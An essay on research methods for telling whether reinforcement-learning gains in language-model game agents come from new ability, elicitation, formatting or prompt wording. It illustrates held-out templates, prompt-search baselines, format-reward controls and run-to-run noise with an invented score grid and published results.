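### A grid of scores

With the environment fixed, the score depends only on the model and the template, so we can write it as S(model, template). Let T be the training template. The researchers also need some held-out templates, here A to E, with the same information as T. A short program should be able to recover the same map, rules and commands from each one, which is a cheap check that nothing is missing. These invented success rates, in percent, show what the results might look like:

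| | T | A | B | C | D | E | Mean of A–E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 30 |
| Trained agent | 78 | 45 | 55 | 62 | 66 | 72 | 60 |
| Gain | 73 | 25 | 30 | 32 | 31 | 32 | 30 |

Four quantities summarize the grid:

- gain under T = S(trained, T) − S(starting, T) = 78 − 5 = 73
- portable gain = mean gain over the held-out templates = 60 − 30 = 30
- template-specific remainder = gain under T − portable gain = 73 − 30 = 43
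- gain over the best-prompted starting model = S(trained, T) − highest S(starting, p) = 78 − 40 = 38

The remainder mixes two effects that have different consequences:

43 = (30 − 5) + (78 − 60) = 25 + 18

Of the 43 points, 25 come from the starting model's handicap under T, where it scored 5, compared with an average of 30 with other templates. The other 18 come from the trained agent's advantage under T. Someone who uses the agent with a different template loses only those 18 points, so calling all 43 prompt overfitting would exaggerate the problem.

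The gain over the starting model with its best prompt matters most to someone deciding whether to train at all. Switching the prompt from T to E would have raised the untrained model's score by 35 points with almost no effort.

A gain that carries over to other templates may still be elicitation. Suppose training made the agent list the boxes before moving, which the starting model could do but rarely did. That habit would help under every template, even though the agent had learned nothing new about Sokoban. Random rewards had a similar effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B by making it write more code. Five templates are also a small sample, and a sixth might have raised the starting model's score to 60.

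### An equal prompt search for the starting model

Researchers can test for elicitation by searching for a better prompt for the starting model, using as many attempts at the task as training used. This makes the comparison fairer, because training usually fits the weights to the prompt over thousands of attempts, while the starting model is tested with one prompt that nobody fitted to it.

Such searches can achieve a lot. In *GEPA* (2025), a language model repeatedly rewrites prompts after reading the results of earlier attempts. With Qwen3 8B, this beat reinforcement learning by an average of 6 percent across six tasks and used up to 35 times fewer attempts. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) applied the same search to two other tasks, and there reinforcement learning came out ahead:

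| Task | Untrained model | Untrained, with prompt search | Trained | Prompt search, then training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeIO | 22.8 | 30.2 | 41.4 | 41.5 |
| HoVer-hard | 2.6 | 10.1 | 19.7 | 19.3 |

Prompt search alone produced 40 and 44 percent of the gain from training. Starting training from the better prompt barely changed the final score, as with Liu and colleagues' three templates.

A search can also repair a prompt that misleads the model. In BabyAI, Fernandes and colleagues raised the single-prompt agent's average from 29.3 to 49.0 percent by rewriting its minimal prompt. In one such run, nearly two thirds of the gain came from the pick-up task, where success rose from 16.7 to 74.2 percent. The original prompt had described the "pick up" command incorrectly, so the search may mostly have corrected that mistake.

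The gap that remains after a prompt search is better evidence of new ability than the original gain, but it can still overstate or understate what training added. The search may have missed a better prompt, which would make training look more useful than it was. It may also have added advice such as "never push a box into a corner", in which case the untrained model's score would include knowledge from the prompt. To prevent this, the researchers could let the search change instructions but not add facts or strategy. They should also test the trained agent with the new prompt.

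### Training again with one thing changed

The next controls each need another training run. One rewards the model only for correct format, so any gain it produces doesn't depend on feedback about whether the model solved the task.

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, ran this control on mathematics. Their format check required an answer that mathematical software could read, whether or not it was correct. These are average scores on three benchmarks, with the share of the ordinary gain that the format reward achieved:

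| Starting model | Before | Format reward only | Correctness reward | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 51.6 | 53.0 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with extra mathematics training | 18.7 | 30.4 | 38.7 | 59% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 27.7 | 32.9 | 44% |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewarding format alone and rewarding correct answers gave nearly the same scores for the first 15 steps, after which the format-only run stopped improving. Xin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly activates knowledge the model already has, which fits the Qwen results well. With Mathstral, the format reward alone achieved less than half of the gain, but adding a reward for replies of moderate length raised the score to 31.8, close to the 32.9 from rewarding correct answers. So a shortfall under the format reward alone doesn't show that the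 rest of the gain needed feedback about correctness. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) also found that a format reward helped a small Qwen model a great deal, but the model still scored below one trained on correctness.

A gain from rewarding format alone may include better reasoning, because practice in finishing a readable answer may also improve the reasoning a model produces. But *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes runs in which the format reward reaches its maximum while accuracy stays at zero. The researchers should therefore plot the format and accuracy rewards separately.

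Another control would train an agent with a prompt that doesn't name the desired behavior. For *Thinking by Doing*, this means deleting the clause that asks for analysis, reflection and planning but keeping the tags. If the new agent reflects as often as the original, and more often than the starting model does with the same shortened prompt, then training increased reflection without a request for it. If the new agent wins as often as the original but rarely reflects, then the original agent's reflection was mostly a response to the instruction.

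The deletion has to happen before training. Deleting the clause only at test time takes less compute, but the result is harder to interpret. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a study of unwanted behavior, reports that when the training prompt explicitly requests a trait, the trained model may show less of it without the request. A single word could change the effect. In one experiment, prompts that mentioned "malice" suppressed the unwanted behavior almost completely, while prompts that mentioned being "evil" were less effective. The models in that study learned from example replies rather than rewards, so it's unclear whether an agent trained to reflect on request would behave the same way. If it did, it could stop reflecting without the clause even though training had improved its reflection.

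A third run would omit the thinking step, so the agent writes only commands. The researchers would then test this agent, the original agent and the starting model, each with and without thinking. If the command-only agent gains as much as the original one, the written reasoning wasn't needed for the gain. If it gains much less, the reasoning helped, though the extra computation may matter as well as the content. Measuring how much the traces depend on the situation can help separate these two effects.

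### What kind of failure, and where

To separate formatting errors from poor play, the software should record whether each attempt failed because of an unreadable reply, an illegal command, or legal moves that didn't solve the level. If training mostly reduces unreadable replies, the agent has mostly learned the format.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) tracked whether answers followed the prompt's format while they trained models to reason in Greek. After the models had learned from written examples, 24 percent of answers lacked the requested final line. Reinforcement learning reduced that share to 2.5 percent, while a control run with random rewards left it flat. The control run shows that further training alone would not have fixed the format.

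The software also has to recognize equivalent answers. *What Broke & Why* gives the example of a program that looks for the last number in a reply and treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different. In a game, the same mistake could be rejecting "up" when the expected command is "move up". A strict rule is reasonable if real users' software would also reject "up", but the researchers should report scores under both strict and lenient rules.

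The researchers should also give the Sokoban agent and the starting model the same short practice with a new format, then test both models in the maze with the old and new formats. A gain that appears only in the old format is probably familiarity with that format, not a skill that applies to both games.

Together, the controls give each explanation a different pattern:

| Explanation | Gain under held-out templates | Starting model after prompt search | Training on format reward alone |
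|---|---|---|---|
| New ability | Large | Still far behind | Small gain |
| Elicitation | Large | Close to the trained agent | May gain a lot |
| Better formatting | Large with the old tags, small with new ones | Close, once its replies are readable | Most of the gain |
| Attachment to wording | Small | May stay behind | Small gain |

Real results will probably mix several of these, and the table is most useful for estimating how much each one contributes.

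### Documenting an "un-engineered" prompt

Since a plain, uniform prompt can still be a tuned one, the claim needs a record of how the prompt came about:

- where the wording came from, including any earlier project
- every version that anyone tried, or at least how many there were
- which models, games and levels the researchers used to try them
- how they chose the final version, and its score next to the others'
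- the date on which they fixed it, relative to the first results from each game

The record should also cover the environment descriptions. An entry might read: "We wrote three versions, tried them on 50 maze levels with the starting model, and kept the third because it produced the most readable replies." This is light prompt engineering, which is acceptable. The entry would also show that Sokoban and the taxi game were not used to choose the prompt.

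Trying more versions of the prompt raises the best measured score even if all the versions are equally good. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 10 versions will appear about 4.6 points better than average, and the best of 50 about 6.7 points better. Testing the chosen version on new levels removes this chance advantage. If it is still better than average there, the advantage is real and the prompt is tuned, even if it looks plain.

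Researchers can also publish the prompt wording and their predictions before training. Kirouane and Petrocheilos did this with their predictions for reinforcement learning. The rate at which a model obeyed an instruction to think in English rose by 9.1 points, a real improvement but smaller than their target. Without the published prediction, they could easily have presented this result simply as a success.

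### Testing with many prompts

The grid extends an older method called multi-prompt evaluation, which scores a model over a set of equivalent templates instead of one. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues argued for this method in *State of What Art?* (2024) after testing 20 models on 39 language tasks, usually with well over a hundred templates per task. Model rankings were strongly consistent across templates on only 2 of the 25 tasks in their main analysis.

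They proposed that the measure should depend on its purpose. A developer choosing one prompt for one product needs the maximum score across prompts, while someone judging a model in general needs the average. These can differ widely. On a rhyming task, two models reached 74 percent with their best templates but averaged only 17 and 15 percent. Most of the models tested are now very old, so the sizes of the gaps are weak evidence about current models, but the measures are still useful.

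Mizrahi and colleagues also advise confirming the best prompt on new questions, because the highest of many scores tends to be inflated by luck. In the invented grid, the starting model's score of 40 under template E needs that check. Without it, a lucky score would make the training gain over the best prompt look too small.

They used a language model to write the templates and found that leaving in the faulty ones, about 10 to 16 percent, hardly changed the ranking of the models. Leaving them in is riskier when testing agents, because a faulty paraphrase of a game's rules can make a task nearly impossible, as the misdescribed command in BabyAI did. Someone should therefore check each template.

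Reporting results for several prompts is now common in some areas. *TREAT* (2025), a test suite for models that write code, averages scores over several prompts and finds that most models keep their rank. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) does something similar for embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for search. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* reports the worst, average and best scores over templates, which were 74, 78 and 80 percent for one version of Llama-3.1-8B. For the invented agent, the same scores over the held-out templates are 45, 60 and 72 percent. The worst score is useful to anyone who can't control how others write the prompt.

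These tests usually compare finished models. To measure what training added, researchers have to run them on the starting model as well.

### Templates as a sample

Nobody cares about templates A to E for their own sake. They stand in for all the reasonable prompts that users might write, much as 256 levels stand in for all Sokoban levels. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains a branch of statistics for this situation, called generalizability theory, in which prompts and repeated runs count as samples from larger populations. Applied to the portable gain, with R training runs and P templates, the standard calculation is roughly:

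variance of the mean gain = σ²(runs)/R + σ²(templates)/P + σ²(runs × templates)/(R × P) + error from the sample of levels

Each σ² is the variance in the gain due to that source. If we ignore the last two terms and assume standard deviations of 4 points between runs and 8 between templates, the standard error with three runs and five templates is √(16/3 + 64/5), or about 4.3 points. With three runs and one template, it is about 8.3 points, and testing more levels wouldn't reduce it. A study with one held-out template is therefore weak evidence of the gain on other templates.

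This average is meaningful only if the templates are comparable. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires that prompt variants keep the same task, content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method. Taken strictly, this rules out averaging a reworded prompt with one that has new tags or no thinking step. That seems right for agents too, because coping with new wording is a different ability from coping with a new output format. The main average should therefore come from templates that keep the tags, with results for new tags reported separately.

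### Noise from testing and from training

Chance affects a model's score during both training and testing. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured the noise from testing by running nine models 20 times each on mathematics benchmarks. They changed only the random seed, which determines which words the software samples. They report swings of 5 to 15 points on small tests. The 2024 AIME has 30 questions, so one answer moves the score by 3.3 points. They recommend at least ten test runs for benchmarks of that size.

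The same model's AIME score differed by up to 8 points between computing clusters, even after averaging over several seeds. A starting score copied from another publication is therefore a poor baseline, and researchers should test both models on the same hardware and software.

With proper testing, several published gains from reinforcement learning were indistinguishable from noise, but others survived. On Minerva Math, where there was little sign of leaked questions, Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 17.3 percent for the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 34.4 percent for the version that Liu and colleagues had trained. The untrained model could probably have scored higher, since Liu and colleagues had got 21.3 percent from it with no template. With that baseline, the gain would be about 13 points instead of 17, though this correction is rough because the two tests used different settings.

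Testing a trained model repeatedly doesn't show how much its score would change if researchers trained it again. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained a model three times on the same written examples, changing only the seed, and it scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent. All the improvements they were trying to explain were smaller than that 7.7-point spread. The lowest-scoring run also failed to give the requested answer line 41 percent of the time, compared with 10 and 3 percent for the others, so some of the variation came from formatting.

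They give a formula for the number of training runs needed for each method in a comparison, with a 90 percent chance of detecting a true difference of Δ points at the usual 5 percent threshold:

n ≈ 2 × (3.24 × σ ÷ Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs, which was 4.4 points in their case. If Shu and colleagues' agents varied by the same amount, about two runs per method would be enough to detect the 14-point advantage of their full method over plain interactive training in Sokoban. Detecting the 5 points they attribute to the falling turn limit would take about 17 runs per method. They tested each agent on 2,048 attempts per game but report no repeated training runs.

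Their real noise may be much lower. *MLToolBench* (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter agent three times with reinforcement learning and found standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.0 points. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found about half a point or less for a 32-billion-parameter model that writes code, and 0.7 to 1.0 for a smaller one. *SD-Search* (2026) found a standard deviation of 0.8 points across five runs of a search agent, and describes five as a modest number. If σ is 1 point, the formula requires only one run per method for a 5-point difference, but one run isn't enough to estimate σ.

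All of those figures come from tests in the usual format. The noise may be larger under held-out templates, because training gives the agent no feedback on how it behaves with them. Aissi and colleagues' smallest agent, trained on four templates, varied by 11 points between runs on the fifth. Researchers should measure the noise under held-out templates instead of assuming it is the same.

### Objections

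Compute is an obstacle mainly for the extra training runs. In *Thinking by Doing*, one score takes 2,048 attempts, so testing two models with six templates each would take 24,576. That is as many attempts as 96 training steps, at 256 per step, but the tests would need less compute than those steps because each test attempt is a single reply and no weights are updated. With two attempts per level instead of eight, the tests would need as many attempts as 24 steps. Mizrahi and colleagues describe a way to estimate an average with even less compute, which is to choose a template at random for each question.

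Another worry, and a fair one about searches for the single worst template, is that researchers can make any agent fail by writing prompts no sensible person would use. When measuring average performance across templates, they could address this by giving several developers the rules and the list of commands and having each write a prompt independently. The starting model's scores can also help identify confusing templates, which should hurt its performance too. But a model that already scores 2 percent can't fall much further, so a strong model from outside the study is also worth testing. OpenAI's o3 solved 98.83 percent of the standard Sokoban levels under Shu and colleagues' prompt. If it did as well under a new template, that template must contain what a capable player needs.

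The best argument for a single fixed prompt is fairness. If each laboratory wrote its own, some would put in much more effort, and the results would partly reflect skill at prompt writing. A fixed prompt also makes an experiment easy to repeat. But the same prompt may not suit every model equally well. Under Shu and colleagues' prompt, GPT-5 solved 96.88 percent of the Sokoban levels but only 36.72 percent of the taxi tasks, while o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, solved 83.20 and 83.98 percent. GPT-5 may be worse at navigating a taxi around a 5-by-5 grid, or it may have misread part of the task description. A second template could help decide between these explanations. The test grid includes the fixed prompt as its first column, so adding other templates keeps the original comparison.

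### A minimum for a small laboratory

A group with limited computing power could do the following, roughly in this order:

1. Keep a record of every prompt version, and fix the held-out templates before training.
2. Test the starting model and the trained agent under T and five reworded templates with the same tags, on the same levels and equipment.
3. Add one template with new tags and report it separately.
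4. Store every reply, and count unreadable replies, illegal commands and losing moves separately.
5. Search for a better prompt for the starting model. Trying 20 versions on a few dozen levels and retesting the best on new levels is much less than an equal budget, but far better than nothing.
6. Train the main agent three times, and report each run.
7. Train one more agent without the words that name the desired behavior.

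The first five steps need no extra training, and researchers who kept their models can still do most of them after a study is finished. If there is money for only one more run after the main three, the run with the deleted words is probably more useful than the one with the format reward. Stored replies already give a fair idea of how much of the gain came from formatting, but they can't show whether the agent would have reflected and planned without being told to.
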